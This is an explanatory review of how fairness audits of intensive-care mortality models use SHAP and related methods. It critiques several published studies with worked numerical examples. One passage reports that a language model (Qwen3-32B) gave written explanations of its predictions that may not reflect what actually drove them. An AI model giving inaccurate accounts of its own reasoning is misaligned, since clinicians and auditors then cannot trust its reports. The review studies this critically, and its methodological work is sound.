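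Other evidence points away from the coding as the cause. Meng and colleagues' comments imply that insurance mattered most for patients with Medicare or Medicaid, but alphabetical coding would give "Other" the highest number. Some of the methods also don't depend on distance from a baseline. In a linear model, ArchDetect would give every group with a nonzero code the same score. Feature permutation, which swaps values between patients, would give White patients the lowest score, because most swaps would replace "White" with "White". If these two methods also ranked ethnicity highest for White patients, the coding would be an unlikely cause, but the pooled chart doesn't show their results separately.

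Meng and colleagues report that 15.1% of patients with "unknown" ethnicity died, compared with 6.6% of White patients, 5.9% of Black patients and 5.3% of Hispanic patients. Whether ethnicity was recorded is therefore a stronger predictor of death than which ethnicity was recorded. A model that learns this will predict lower risk for patients with a recorded ethnicity, and SHAP will attribute that reduction to the ethnicity feature.

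Coding can't be confirmed as the cause, but the ranking isn't good evidence that the models treat White patients differently. Reversing the codes and retraining would be an easy test. If the highest importance moved to the group at the other end of the list, the coding would be responsible. The settings recommended earlier would avoid the problem.

### AUROC gaps and mortality

Meng and colleagues also compared AUROC between groups defined by ethnicity, sex, age, marital status and insurance. The largest gap was 0.08 overall and 0.11 among patients with blood cancers or metastatic cancer. The models were generally more accurate for patients under 55 than for older ones. Groups with higher mortality had lower AUROCs, with a correlation of −0.922.

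Case mix could produce this correlation without any unequal treatment. Many young patients have a very low risk, so a model easily ranks them below the patients who die. In a group where almost everyone is seriously ill, the patients who survive look more like those who die, so they are harder to rank. The reported p-value, below 0.00001, overstates the certainty because each patient belongs to several groups, so the points are not independent.

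Small numbers limit what the ethnic comparisons can show. A test set with a fifth of the data would have about 250 Asian patients with 21 deaths, and about 300 Hispanic patients with 16 deaths. With 21 deaths, an AUROC of 0.93 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.08, as large as the biggest gap in the study. Among the cancer patients, AutoInt's AUROC for the smallest group was 0.546, close to chance. If that group was Asian patients, as the overall counts suggest, it probably had about 20 test patients and three or four deaths.

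The fairness analysis also left out patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "unknown" or "unable to obtain". They made up 11% of the stays but 22% of the deaths, so the published comparison omits many of the patients whom it is most important for a mortality model to identify.

Meng and colleagues then looked for a link between attribution and accuracy. For each demographic feature, they plotted its importance against the lowest AUROC among its groups. With DeepLIFT and DeepLiftSHAP, age was the most important feature and had the lowest of these AUROCs, while ethnicity and sex were the least important and had much higher ones. They saw no clear pattern with the other methods. This is weak support for using attribution to predict where a model will be less accurate, because the trend covers only five features and appeared with only two of 11 methods.

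Meng and colleagues drew different conclusions from the same AUROCs in their preprint and journal article. They called the models "fair in general" in the preprint, but reported unfairness in the journal abstract, citing unequal use of mechanical ventilation and the models' unequal reliance on racial attributes. The ventilation figures describe how the hospital treated patients, so the evidence that the models are unfair comes mainly from the attribution rankings, which the coding of ethnicity may have distorted.

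### A language model with similar reasons and different errors

Zhang and colleagues audited Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose language model, without training it on hospital data. They gave it a description of each patient's first day in intensive care and asked for a probability of death, three key factors and its reasoning. With a basic prompt, its AUROC was 0.806 on the 13,546 test patients from MIMIC-IV. XGBoost, a tree-based model they trained on similar patients, scored 0.866.

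One audit measured reliance on features by comparing the key factors in the model's answers between groups. For White and Black patients, the cosine similarity was 0.995, where 1 means identical, and the top three factors overlapped by 0.956 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet the false positive rate, the share of survivors for whom the model predicted death, was 0.251 for White patients and 0.193 for Black patients. If both groups died at the overall rate, this gap is about five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

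Cosine similarity is a blunt measure here. Suppose it compares how often the model lists each factor, and that the percentages are as follows.

| Factor | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Organ failure score | 95% | 95% |
| Severity score | 90% | 90% |
| Coma score | 85% | 80% |
| Lactate | 20% | 15% |
| Ethnicity | 10% | 20% |

Ethnicity appears twice as often in group B, but the cosine similarity is 0.997 because it depends mostly on the common factors. Large relative differences in rare factors barely affect it.

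The listed factors may also not be the ones that determined the prediction. SHAP values come from changing a model's inputs and recording how its output changes, while Zhang and colleagues used the model's written explanation of its own prediction. Such explanations can be unreliable. In one of their examples, the model lowered the predicted risk for a 65-year-old White man from 0.55 to 0.45, and its explanation cited a tendency to overestimate risk in non-White patients.

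Each fairness figure in Zhang and colleagues' table is the difference between two false positive rates. For White and Black patients, for example, it is 0.251 − 0.193 = 0.058. The table labels this measure "Equal Opportunity Difference", which normally compares true positive rates, and the methods section defines it through false negative rates. The paper doesn't give false negative rates by ethnicity, so a reader can't tell whether the model's lower false positive rate for Black patients came with more missed deaths.

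Age may account for some of the gap. The false positive rate was 0.323 for patients aged 60 or over and 0.143 for younger adults. For age alone to produce the ethnic gap, the share of survivors aged 60 or over would have to be about 32 percentage points higher among White patients than among Black patients. That is a large difference, so severity of illness or the model's treatment of the two groups probably also plays a part.

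Zhang and colleagues tested three other prompts. One told the model to be fair, another also asked it to reason step by step, and the "case prompt" added the correct outcome for a similar past patient for whom the model had made a mistake.

| Prompt | Cosine similarity, White and Black | False positive rate, White | False positive rate, Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.995 | 0.251 | 0.193 | 0.058 |
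| Fairness instruction | 0.999 | 0.309 | 0.235 | 0.074 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.998 | 0.221 | 0.175 | 0.046 |
| Case prompt | 0.999 | 0.253 | 0.248 | 0.005 |

The fairness instruction widened the gap in errors between Black and White patients and the case prompt almost closed it, although the listed factors had the same cosine similarity under both. The similarity of the listed factors is therefore a poor guide to differences in errors. The case prompt narrowed the gap mainly by increasing false alarms for Black patients, while the false alarm rate for White patients hardly changed.

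### Adding race to a model and retraining it

Karim, Pias and colleagues, in *AI/ML Trustworthiness for Medical Predictions*, measured the effect of race on predictions directly. Using their DiffImp method, they trained the same type of model without demographic information, with gender, with race, and with both, then compared the predictions. They used an LSTM, a Transformer and BERT, a small language model that they trained on text versions of the records. The data covered the first 48 hours of intensive care for 21,139 patients in MIMIC-III and 30,680 in eICU. They trained each version three times and averaged the results.

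Adding race barely changed overall performance. But with the LSTM on MIMIC-III, recall of deaths among Asian patients (the share of deaths the model identified) fell from 0.79 to 0.46. This drop of 33 percentage points is the 41.9% relative fall given in the paper's abstract.

The figure is based on very few patients. The published percentages fit a test set of 63 Asian patients, 13 of whom died. If so, the model had 39 chances to identify a death over three runs. It identified 31 without race (79%) and 18 with it (46%), so it missed about four more patients per run with race. By the same reasoning, the Transformer's fall in recall for Hispanic patients, from 0.9 to 0.6, comes from ten deaths, nine of which it identified without race and six with it. Karim and colleagues note that the differences were not statistically significant.

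The threshold is another likely cause. Karim and colleagues chose a new one for each version of each model, and adding demographic information generally raised it. The LSTM's threshold on MIMIC-III ranged from 0.17 to 0.28 across the four versions. A higher threshold flags fewer patients, and the LSTM's recall of deaths fell in every subgroup, not only among Asian patients. Using the same threshold for all versions, or choosing thresholds that flag the same share of patients, would separate this effect from the effect of race.

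The direction also varied between models, so these results do not show a consistent effect of race. For the Transformer on MIMIC-III, adding race raised balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of deaths and survivals correctly predicted) for Asian patients from 0.78 to 0.85. Adding race wrongly changed the prediction from survival to death for 8.5% of Asian patients with BERT and for none with the LSTM.

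Retraining alone can change predictions, as Karim and colleagues acknowledge. Because they did three runs of each version, an auditor can count how many predictions change between two runs without race, then check whether adding race changes more predictions than that.

### Crediting features with fairness in a sepsis model

SHAP shows which features contribute to predictions, but not which ones cause a gap in errors between groups. Chang, Wang and Yang (2024) proposed a method for identifying the features that cause the gap in *Explainable AI for Fair Sepsis Mortality Predictive Model*. They used 9,349 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-IV, 83.4% of them White, and combined all other patients of known race into a "Non-White" group. They also removed every patient with a value in the top or bottom 2% for any feature, which probably excluded many of the sickest.

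They trained a logistic regression on 15 features, then adjusted its coefficients to make the true positive and false positive rates more equal between the two groups. The adjustment reduced the gap in true positive rates from 0.071 to 0.002 and the gap in false positive rates from 0.064 to 0.015, but it also lowered AUROC from 0.746 to 0.723.

To find which features were responsible, they shuffled one feature at a time among the patients and recalculated the average of the two gaps for the original model and the adjusted one. Write these as $E_{\text{original}}$ and $E_{\text{fair}}$. The score of feature *i* is the average over 100 shuffles of

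$$\delta_i = E_{\text{fair}}-E_{\text{original}}$$

with feature *i* shuffled. Chang and colleagues interpret a more negative score as a larger contribution to fairness. Temperature and the SOFA score, a measure of organ failure, had the most negative scores, below −0.06. Age, a comorbidity index and the severity score APACHE III were the closest to zero, above −0.03, although SHAP ranked them as the three most important features in the adjusted model. Chang and colleagues conclude that the features that contribute most to predictions contribute least to fairness.

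The formula doesn't support this conclusion. Without any shuffling, the average gap is 0.068 for the original model and 0.008 for the adjusted one, a difference of −0.060. If neither model used a feature, shuffling it would change nothing, and its score would be −0.060. Temperature and the SOFA score therefore score close to what an irrelevant feature would. Shuffling age, the comorbidity index or APACHE III removes at least half of the improvement, which suggests that the improvement depends on them. The coefficients fit this reading, because the adjustment gave these three features more weight and barely changed the weights of temperature and the SOFA score.

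Even the reversed ranking is an imperfect measure, because shuffling an important feature makes both models' predictions less accurate, which can narrow the gap between groups in both models and push the score towards zero. Subtracting the unshuffled difference of −0.060 from every score would at least give irrelevant features a score of zero.

Race had a coefficient close to zero in both models and ranked 13th of the 15 features by SHAP in the adjusted model. The original model still had gaps of about 7 percentage points in its error rates. Those gaps must come mostly from the other features, the threshold or differences between the patients.

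### Comparing the four audits

| Audit | Data | Measure of reliance | Fewest deaths in a group's test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | MIMIC-IV | Ranks from 11 attribution methods | About 16 (Hispanic) |
| Zhang and colleagues | MIMIC-IV | Factors listed by a language model | About 22 (Asian) |
| Karim and colleagues | MIMIC-III and eICU | Retraining with and without race | About 10 (Hispanic, MIMIC-III) |
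| Chang and colleagues | MIMIC-IV, sepsis only | Shuffling one feature at a time | About 58 (Non-White) |

Three of the audits suggest that ethnicity, as an input, has little influence on these models overall. Ethnicity was among the least important demographic features under DeepLIFT, adding race barely changed overall performance in DiffImp, and the ethnicity coefficient in the sepsis model was close to zero. Error rates still differed between groups, as they did in Wang and colleagues' opioid-treatment models, which did not use race as an input.

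Differences in attribution and differences in errors did not reliably occur together. The language model listed nearly the same factors for White and Black patients but made more false alarms for White patients. Meng and colleagues found large differences in how highly ethnicity ranked, but only small gaps in AUROC between ethnic groups. These cases don't prove that SHAP values would behave the same way, since neither study measured reliance with well-chosen SHAP settings. But Mougan and colleagues' results allow for both patterns, because comparing features one at a time can miss a difference in predictions, and groups with equal predictions can have different SHAP values.

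The audits differ in which patients they assign to each ethnic group. Meng et al. and Zhang et al. both studied first intensive care stays in MIMIC-IV, with 43,005 and about 45,000 patients respectively, so their ethnic mixes should be similar.

| Recorded ethnicity | Meng and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| White | 68.2% | 54.1% |
| Black | 9.2% | 15.6% |
| Asian | 2.9% | 1.1% |
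| All others, including unknown | 19.7% | 29.2% |

Sampling error can't explain differences this large in groups of this size. The teams must have used different database releases, rules for including patients or ways of merging the labels. The merging is the easiest of these to check. Until auditors publish every original label and the group they assigned it to, two audits of "Black patients in MIMIC-IV" may describe different people.

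## Finding the cause of a difference: the patients, the measurements or the model

An attribution gap that remains after testing for noise can have several causes. Patients in one group may be older or sicker, staff may test them less often, a device may misread their values, or a different mix of patients may reach intensive care. The model may also respond differently to the same values. SHAP values alone are rarely enough to distinguish these causes, so the auditor has to compare carefully chosen patients and sometimes use data that the model never had.

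| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| The groups differ in the feature itself | Compare SHAP values between patients with the same value of the feature |
| The model combines the feature with something else | Match the patients on other features too |
| Staff tested one group less often | Recalculate with only the patients whom staff tested |
| A device misreads one group | Compare its readings with a more accurate measurement |
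| Different patients reach intensive care | Compare admission rates in the population, and count deaths after discharge |

### Patients with the same feature value

In a linear model, a feature's signed attribution gap equals its coefficient times the difference between the group averages, so a large gap can arise even though the same coefficient applies to every patient. To check whether this explains a gap, one can plot each patient's SHAP value for the feature against the patient's value of it, with one colour per group. In a linear model, all the points lie on one straight line, and the groups differ only in where their patients fall along it. If the model adds up its effects in log-odds, the plotted SHAP values should be in log-odds too.

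If patients with the same lactate have different SHAP values for lactate, the model must contain an interaction, but not necessarily one with ethnicity. The two-feature model from the earlier sections uses age and lactate. High lactate gets +16 points in a patient over 75 and +8 in a younger one. In the example hospital, 10 of the 16 high-lactate patients in group B are over 75, compared with 15 of the 34 in group A. The average SHAP value of high lactate is therefore 13.0 in group B and 11.5 in group A, although ethnicity is not an input to the model.

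Reweighting shows how much of a gap comes from each source. In that hospital, the signed attribution gap for lactate was 10.0 points, and 80% of group B had high lactate, compared with 42.5% of group A. If the auditor weights group B's patients so that 42.5% have high lactate, the gap falls to 0.6 points, so the other 9.4 points come from the difference in lactate case mix. Weighting by age as well removes the remaining 0.6 points.

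With the same background data, two patients with identical inputs always get identical SHAP values. If ethnicity is not an input, matching patients on every feature therefore removes any gap between groups, whatever its cause. The auditor learns more from seeing which features have to be matched before the gap disappears. If ethnicity is an input and a gap in the SHAP values of lactate remains between patients who match on everything else, the model has learned an interaction between ethnicity and lactate. An effect of ethnicity that is the same for everyone in a group would appear in the SHAP values of ethnicity instead.

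Exact matching on dozens of measurements is impossible, so the auditor matches on the feature in question and the few that interact with it most. Even this is difficult when a group is small. Dividing 154 Asian patients into five lactate bands and four age bands leaves an average of fewer than eight patients per combination.

### Tests that staff did not order

Staff do not order every test for every patient, and most models need a value for every feature, so researchers fill in the missing values. For example, in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022) replaced each missing value with the average of its column in their models of eICU patients.

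In a linear model, a patient whose lactate equals the background average gets a SHAP value of zero for lactate. If the software fills in missing lactate values with that average, untested patients also get zero. Suppose lactate has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.20 among tested patients in both groups, but staff test 90% of one group and 60% of the other. The group importance of lactate is then 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18 in the first group and 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12 in the second, and the difference comes entirely from the testing rates.

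Other ways of filling in missing results distort the SHAP values differently. Some researchers assume that a test nobody ordered would have been normal. With a coefficient of 0.2, a background average of 2.0 and a normal value of 1.0, every untested patient gets a SHAP value of −0.20, as if a reassuring result had come back. Both groups now have an importance of 0.20, so the difference in importance disappears, but the 40% of patients in the second group who were untested pull its signed mean down.

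Using each group's own average seems fairer, but Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022), in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, proved that it can make the filled-in values worse for the group that it should help. They describe three reasons why tests go missing more often in some groups:

- Patients have less access to good care, so staff have fewer chances to test them.
- Guidelines written for one population don't prompt the test when another population has different symptoms.
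- Clinicians order a test only when they expect an abnormal result.

Filling in missing results with a group's average causes the most trouble when clinicians test only the patients they expect to have abnormal results. Suppose they measure lactate only in the patients in a group who look very ill. The tested patients average 3.0, the untested ones would have averaged 1.2, and all tested patients in the hospital average 2.2. Using the group average makes the untested patients' lactate 1.8 too high, while using the hospital average makes it only 1.0 too high. The group average would also give these fairly well patients positive SHAP values for lactate. We can't tell from the data which method is better, because that depends on the results of tests that nobody did. On MIMIC-III, Jeanselme and colleagues found that methods with similar overall performance could affect marginalised groups differently.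 An auditor can fill in the missing values in two or three ways, retrain the model each time and report whether the difference in attributions between groups changes.

A simpler check is to recalculate group importance for tested patients only and to report the share tested next to each feature. Adding a yes/no feature for whether staff ordered the test also helps, because the decision to test and the result then get separate SHAP values. Jeanselme and colleagues cite studies in which whether a test was done was more closely related to the outcome than the test's result.

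The real difference in lactate testing between ethnic groups seems to be small. In *Potential source of bias in AI models*, Pradhan, Haug and Abu Hussein (2025) studied 19,635 patients with sepsis in MIMIC-IV, of whom 15,601 (79%) had a lactate result. After adjustment for illness and other factors, the odds of a test on the first day were 1.19 times as high for Black patients as for White patients (95% interval 1.06 to 1.34). The odds ratios for Asian patients (1.08) and Hispanic patients (0.98) were compatible with no difference. Repeat tests were about equally frequent in all four groups.

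If 79% of White patients had a test, an odds ratio of 1.19 would mean about 82% of Black patients did. With gaps filled by the average, this difference would change lactate's group importance by only 3% or 4%, so missing tests could not explain a large gap in this population. Lactate levels differed more. Among tested patients, the median was 2.5 in non-White patients and 2.2 in White patients, although both groups had the same median organ failure score. That is a difference in case mix, and it would produce a signed attribution gap even in an unbiased model. The result may not hold for patients without sepsis, for whom lactate tests are less routine.

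A cause found at one hospital may not apply at another. Singh and colleagues used an algorithm to search for possible causal links in data from 70,126 stays at 179 hospitals. It linked race directly to four of six vital signs, four of six laboratory tests and whether the patient came for planned surgery. Four of these nine features also varied between hospitals. When they moved models from one hospital to another, the typical gap in false negative rates between minority and majority patients was about 9 percentage points, and the group with the higher rate differed between pairs of hospitals.

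### Devices that read differently

A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen saturation from light passed through a finger. Measuring saturation in an arterial blood sample is more accurate but more invasive. In *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022), oximeter readings were on average 1.71 percentage points above the arterial value for all patients, 2.60 points for Black patients and 2.47 for Asian patients. The gap between Black and White patients was 0.93 points at high readings and widened at lower readings, where the reading matters most.

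Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five models of fingertip pulse oximeter on 903 critically ill adults in 24 English intensive care units, and compared patients by skin tone instead of recorded ethnicity. BMJ Group's *Home fingertip oxygen monitors less accurate for people with darker skin tones* reports that readings were 0.6 to 1.5 points higher for patients with darker skin. The devices also missed low oxygen more often in these patients.

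Comparing patients with the same feature value is the right check for case mix, but it can't detect a device that overestimates oxygen saturation more in Black patients than in White patients. Suppose a model lowers the log-odds of death by 0.10 for each extra point of saturation, and two patients both have a true saturation of 88%. If the device shows 90% for one and 91% for the other, the second patient's SHAP value is 0.10 lower. Among patients whose device shows 91%, everyone gets the same SHAP value for saturation, but the Black patients have a lower true saturation on average than the White patients. An auditor who matched patients on the recorded reading would therefore find no gap in SHAP values.

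To find the error, an auditor needs patients with an oximeter reading and an arterial sample taken at nearly the same time. The auditor can then calculate these patients' SHAP values once with each measurement and compare the groups. Staff usually take arterial samples from sicker patients, so the result may not hold for everyone. Without paired measurements, a higher death rate in one group among patients with the same reading and similar illness is a warning sign, though it could have other causes.

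In *A Data-Driven Framework for the Assessment and Mitigation of Clinical Measurement Disparities*, Martins (2024) compared whole models in this way, training them to predict death in hospital and worsening organ failure, once with oximeter readings and once with arterial values. Martins found that performance differed for some ethnic groups. Three ways of correcting the readings reduced some of the disparities but did not help overall.

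### Who reaches intensive care

The data contain only patients who were admitted to intensive care. If the threshold for admission differs between groups, patients from different groups with identical records may differ in ways that weren't recorded.

Plečko, Secombe and colleagues studied this in two countries in *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (2025). The Australian data covered 1,035,890 patients at 181 hospitals, of whom 3.7% were Indigenous. The American data covered 38,844 White and African-American patients from MIMIC-IV, which several audits in the previous section also used. The researchers split the difference in hospital death rates into three parts. A positive number means patients from the majority died more often.

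| Source of the difference in death rates | Australia | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex (in Australia also income and other social conditions) | +1.8 points | +1.1 points |
| Chronic illness, diagnosis and severity | −2.7 points | −1.3 points |
| Minority status, with everything else equal | +0.5 points | +1.0 points |
| Total (majority minus minority) | −0.4 points | +0.8 points |

The total difference in death rate has opposite signs in the two countries, but each part of it has the same sign in both. Minority patients were younger, which lowered their death rate, but they had worse chronic health and more emergency admissions, which raised it. When these factors were held equal, they were still less likely to die than majority patients. This apparent protection came mainly from medical rather than surgical admissions.

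Plečko and colleagues doubt a biological explanation, because the effect appears in two populations with very different ancestry, and a biological effect should also appear after surgery. They suggest instead that poorer access to primary care sends minority patients to intensive care with illnesses that a family doctor could have treated earlier, while only the more severe cases among the majority reach intensive care.

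Suppose, for example, that 100 people in each of two communities develop the same infection. In each community, 60 have a mild form with a 2% risk of death in intensive care, and 40 have a severe form with a 12% risk. The record doesn't distinguish the two forms. In the first community, family doctors cure 45 of the mild cases. In the second, all 100 people go to intensive care.

| | Patients in intensive care | Expected deaths | Death rate |
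|---|---|---|---|
| Good primary care | 15 mild, 40 severe | 0.3 + 4.8 = 5.1 | 9.3% |
| Poor primary care | 60 mild, 40 severe | 1.2 + 4.8 = 6.0 | 6.0% |

Belonging to the second community looks protective by 3.3 percentage points, although more of its people die.

Plečko and colleagues could test the idea with the Australian data because the database covers 98% of the country's intensive care units, so they could compare it with the census. After adjustment for age, Indigenous people were 182% more likely than others to enter intensive care for a medical reason and 79% more likely for emergency surgery, but 14% less likely for planned surgery. Across 12 combinations of age and type of admission, the apparent protection tended to be larger where the excess of admissions was larger (correlation 0.45). Minority patients in both countries were also more likely to return to intensive care after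 leaving hospital.

A correlation of 0.45 across 12 combinations is moderate support. Plečko and colleagues had no data on how common each disease was in the population, so higher rates of illness could explain part of the excess admissions. They also had no income data for Boston, but argue that including it would make the protective effect larger, since poorer patients are generally more likely to die.

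Black patients made up 11.9% of the Boston patients. With all patients as background, an additive model that learned the one-point effect exactly would give race a SHAP value of about −0.9 points for Black patients and +0.1 for White patients. These values would describe the model correctly, but they would not be evidence that Black patients are more resilient. A model without race would instead overestimate the risk of Black patients by almost a point on average, which an auditor would see as poor calibration.

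Another check is to count deaths after discharge. *Twelve month mortality outcomes*, an Australian study, points out that hospital mortality misses some of the deaths that follow critical illness. After the researchers accounted for the lower median age of Indigenous patients, Indigenous patients had significantly worse outcomes than other patients. So a group can appear protected when only hospital deaths are counted and still have worse survival over a year. MIMIC's data come from a single hospital, so an auditor can't use them to calculate population admission rates. A negative SHAP value for a minority group in MIMIC is therefore best reported with selection as an explanation that hasn't been ruled out.

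### A separate model for each group

Another way to look for differences is to train one model per ethnic group and compare their SHAP values. Liu and Luo (2021), in *Assessing Social Determinants-Related Performance Bias of Machine Learning Models*, did this early on to predict hyperchloremia, an excess of chloride in the blood that often follows large infusions of fluid. They used 33,330 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III and 34 features to train models on all patients and on single groups defined by race, sex or insurance, with four types of algorithm.

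Of the 40 group-specific models, 32 had a lower AUROC on their own group than the model trained on all patients.

| Group | Patients in training | Model for all patients, on this group's test patients | Group's own model, training patients | Group's own model, test patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 16,713 | 0.797 | 0.855 | 0.791 |
| Black | 2,338 | 0.811 | 0.973 | 0.796 |
| Hispanic | 826 | 0.793 | 0.993 | 0.743 |
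| Asian | 480 | 0.854 | 0.996 | 0.809 |

The smaller the group, the closer its model came to a perfect score on the training patients. On new patients, the AUROC fell by 0.18 to 0.25 for the Black, Hispanic and Asian models and by 0.06 for the White model. The Asian model was trained on only about 44 cases of hyperchloremia, so it partly memorised them.

SHAP values differed across the four models. Age mattered less in the Hispanic model, and sex was important in every model except the Black one. The models for minority groups relied more on demographic features and existing illnesses, while laboratory results were central to the model for all patients. In the Asian model, high blood pressure on admission lowered the predicted risk. Liu and Luo suggest that the groups may have distinct disease profiles, but call their analysis exploratory and warn that the minority samples were small.

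Group size alone could produce such differences, because a model that memorises 44 cases will give credit to whatever those patients happened to have in common. Other obstacles would remain even with large groups:

- Each model has its own baseline, and if each group also serves as its own background, the signed gaps disappear.
- A model that fits its training patients too closely makes more extreme predictions, which can make all of its SHAP values larger.
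- Correlated features can swap credit between the models, just as they can when a single model is retrained.

To measure the effect of sample size on the Asian model, an auditor can draw 480 White patients at random, train the same kind of model on them, and repeat this 100 times. If the importance of age in the Asian model falls within the range of those 100 models, it gives no evidence of a difference between Asian and White patients. Alternatively, the auditor can keep one model for everyone and add interactions between ethnicity and a few features chosen in advance. The small group's data are then needed to estimate only a few extra coefficients instead of a whole model.

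### FL-BIAS, a Dutch study in six steps

Parsons and colleagues, whose conditional SHAP values for cancer appeared earlier, combined many of these checks in a procedure called FL-BIAS (Feature-Level Bias Identification and Sensemaking). They published it in October 2026. It uses family doctors' records for 112,872 Dutch patients, 16.2% of them with a non-Western migration background, linked to government data on income and wealth. The models predict whether a patient will go into hospital in the following year, not whether the patient will die. The first three steps examine the data, and the last three examine the models:

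1. Compare how common each feature is in the two groups.
2. Compare which features tend to occur together.
3. Look for other variables, such as income, that could explain a link between group and outcome.
4. Train several models and compare their errors in the two groups.
5. Compare how much each feature contributes to the predictions in each group.
6. Compare how much each feature contributes to the errors in each group.

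Non-Western patients were younger than Dutch patients (42.7 years old on average against 46.5), and a slightly smaller share of them went into hospital (9.1% against 9.8%). They were much more likely to live in low-prosperity households (28.5% against 8.0%). The two groups had broadly similar patterns of co-occurring diagnoses.

A mediation analysis then examined the role of income by estimating how much of the effect of non-Western background on hospital admission passed through prosperity. After adjustment for age and sex, non-Western background was associated with about 0.6 percentage points more hospital admissions through lower prosperity. The remaining direct effect was not distinguishable from zero (p = 0.68). The estimate for prosperity assumes that no unmeasured factor affects both prosperity and hospital admission. A correlation of only −0.1 between the unexplained parts of the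 two would remove the effect. Long-term poor health could create such a correlation, because it can reduce a household's income and also lead to hospital admission.

The main model was a logistic regression on 32 diagnosis groups plus age, sex and prosperity, with an AUROC of 0.729. It missed 34.9% of the hospital admissions of non-Western patients and 33.3% of those of Dutch patients. This gap of 1.6 points could easily be noise, because the non-Western test patients had about 420 admissions, which gives the gap a standard error of about 2.5 points. An XGBoost model missed more than 80% of admissions in both groups.

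**Two kinds of Shapley value.** For step 5, Parsons and colleagues calculated conditional Kernel Shapley values for a simplified model that contained only the eight most serious diagnosis groups. For step 6 they used Cohort Shapley values, which need no artificial patients and can explain any recorded quantity, including an error. For a given patient, the value of a set of features is the average of that quantity over all real patients who match the patient on those features:

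$$v(S)=\text{average error among patients who match this patient on every feature in }S$$

The usual Shapley formula averages the changes in *v* over all orders of the features. Suppose the model misses 35% of all hospital admissions but only 10% of admissions among patients with cancer. For a patient with cancer, in any order where the cancer diagnosis comes first, the expected miss rate falls by 25 points, and that change counts towards cancer's share. Because the method uses only real patients, it avoids impossible combinations of features. But it needs enough matching patients, which is one reason to use only a few yes/no diagnoses.

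Parsons and colleagues trained separate logistic regressions for Dutch and non-Western patients. Cancer had a substantially larger coefficient among non-Western patients, while unstable chronic illness had nearly the same coefficient in both groups (0.520 for Dutch and 0.515 for non-Western patients). In the shared model, however, cancer had a lower group importance for non-Western patients.

Much or all of this second difference may arise because cancer diagnoses were about twice as common among Dutch patients. In an additive model with one coefficient for everybody, that alone would make cancer's importance 1.4 times as high for Dutch patients if all groups shared the same SHAP background, and 2.1 times as high if each group were its own background. The reported ratio is 1.5. The comparison is rough because half of the patients in the SHAP sample were admitted to hospital, and diagnoses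 are more common among such patients.

In the third comparison, the Cohort Shapley values showed that cancer contributed less to missed admissions among non-Western patients than among Dutch patients. This was surprising because a shared model learns a coefficient close to that of the much larger Dutch group. It should therefore underestimate the risk of non-Western patients with cancer, and cancer should contribute more to missed admissions among them.

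Parsons and colleagues think that non-Western patients may take part in cancer screening less often, so doctors find their cancers later, when they are more likely to lead to a hospital admission. This could explain the larger coefficient. Cancer's low frequency and differences in admitted patients' other illnesses could each explain part of its small contribution to missed admissions. The data contain about 470 non-Western patients with a cancer diagnosis, spread over every type and stage, so chance may also have affected the coefficient. Parsons and colleagues did not calculate bootstrap intervals for the Shapley values but recommend doing so in future work.

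Parsons and colleagues couldn't test the explanation about late diagnosis, because the records don't give the stage of a cancer. They suggest splitting the cancer group into early and advanced disease. A missing diagnosis may mean that the patient is healthy or that the doctor never recorded the illness. The records also don't measure access to care, so hospital admission may be a poor measure of need in a group that has difficulty getting care. The measure of prosperity left out education and occupation, because about 30% of those entries were missing. The non-Western group combines people from ten countries of origin. It also includes both immigrants and people born in the Netherlands, and the two groups may use health care differently.

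The models also predict poorly, which makes their feature contributions less reliable. Parsons and colleagues therefore treat the differences as hypotheses, and ask doctors and others who know how the records were created to interpret them.

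## Skewed training data and skewed generators

In the Dutch study, cancer had a larger coefficient among non-Western patients than among Dutch patients, but a shared model has only one coefficient for both. That coefficient mostly reflects the larger group, so the model's SHAP values can look the same in every group even though its predictions are wrong for the smaller one. Synthetic patient records, which researchers use to protect privacy and balance unequal groups, can worsen or hide this problem.

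### Equal SHAP values from a model that is wrong for one group

Suppose a risk score truly rises by 0.8 for each extra unit of lactate in group A and by 0.3 in group B. Lactate has the same mean and spread in both groups, and so does everything else the model might use. Group A makes up 90% of the training patients. A linear model with one coefficient for lactate learns the average of the two slopes, weighted by group size:

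$$0.9\times 0.8+0.1\times 0.3=0.75$$

Suppose half of each group has a lactate one unit above the mean and the other half one unit below. Every patient then has a SHAP value of +0.75 or −0.75 for lactate. Group importance is 0.75 in both groups and the signed group means are zero, so an auditor finds no attribution gap. The true effects are 0.8 and 0.3, so the SHAP values overstate the effect of lactate 2.5 times for group B. The error comes from the model, which uses the same slope for everybody, and the SHAP values describe that model accurately.

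Some common checks miss it too. The model's prediction is 0.45 too high for group B patients with high lactate and 0.45 too low for those with low lactate. These errors cancel, so the mean predicted risk in group B is exactly right. AUROC within group B doesn't change either, because lactate is the only feature and a steeper slope doesn't change the order of patients by predicted risk.

The calibration slope reveals the error. The auditor calculates it by fitting a line that predicts the actual outcome from the model's prediction, separately in each group. A slope of 1 is correct, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. Here the slope is 0.8/0.75 = 1.07 in group A and 0.3/0.75 = 0.40 in group B. If the risk score scatters around its line with a standard deviation of 1, 150 test patients from group B give a 95% interval of about 0.19 to 0.61, clearly below 1. An audit of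 deaths needs more patients, because a yes-or-no outcome carries less information.

A model with an interaction between ethnicity and lactate can learn both slopes, but the SHAP value of lactate still won't be 0.3 per unit in group B. With all patients as background, the model's average slope is 0.75 while ethnicity is unknown. For a group B patient whose lactate is one unit above the mean, the calculation is:

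| Order | Change when ethnicity becomes known | Change when lactate becomes known |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity, then lactate | 0 | +0.30 |
| Lactate, then ethnicity | −0.45 | +0.75 |
| SHAP value | −0.225 | +0.525 |

The group importance of lactate is therefore 0.775 in group A and 0.525 in group B, a ratio of 1.5, although the true slopes differ by a factor of 2.7. Adding each patient's SHAP values for lactate and ethnicity before taking absolute values gives the correct 0.8 and 0.3.

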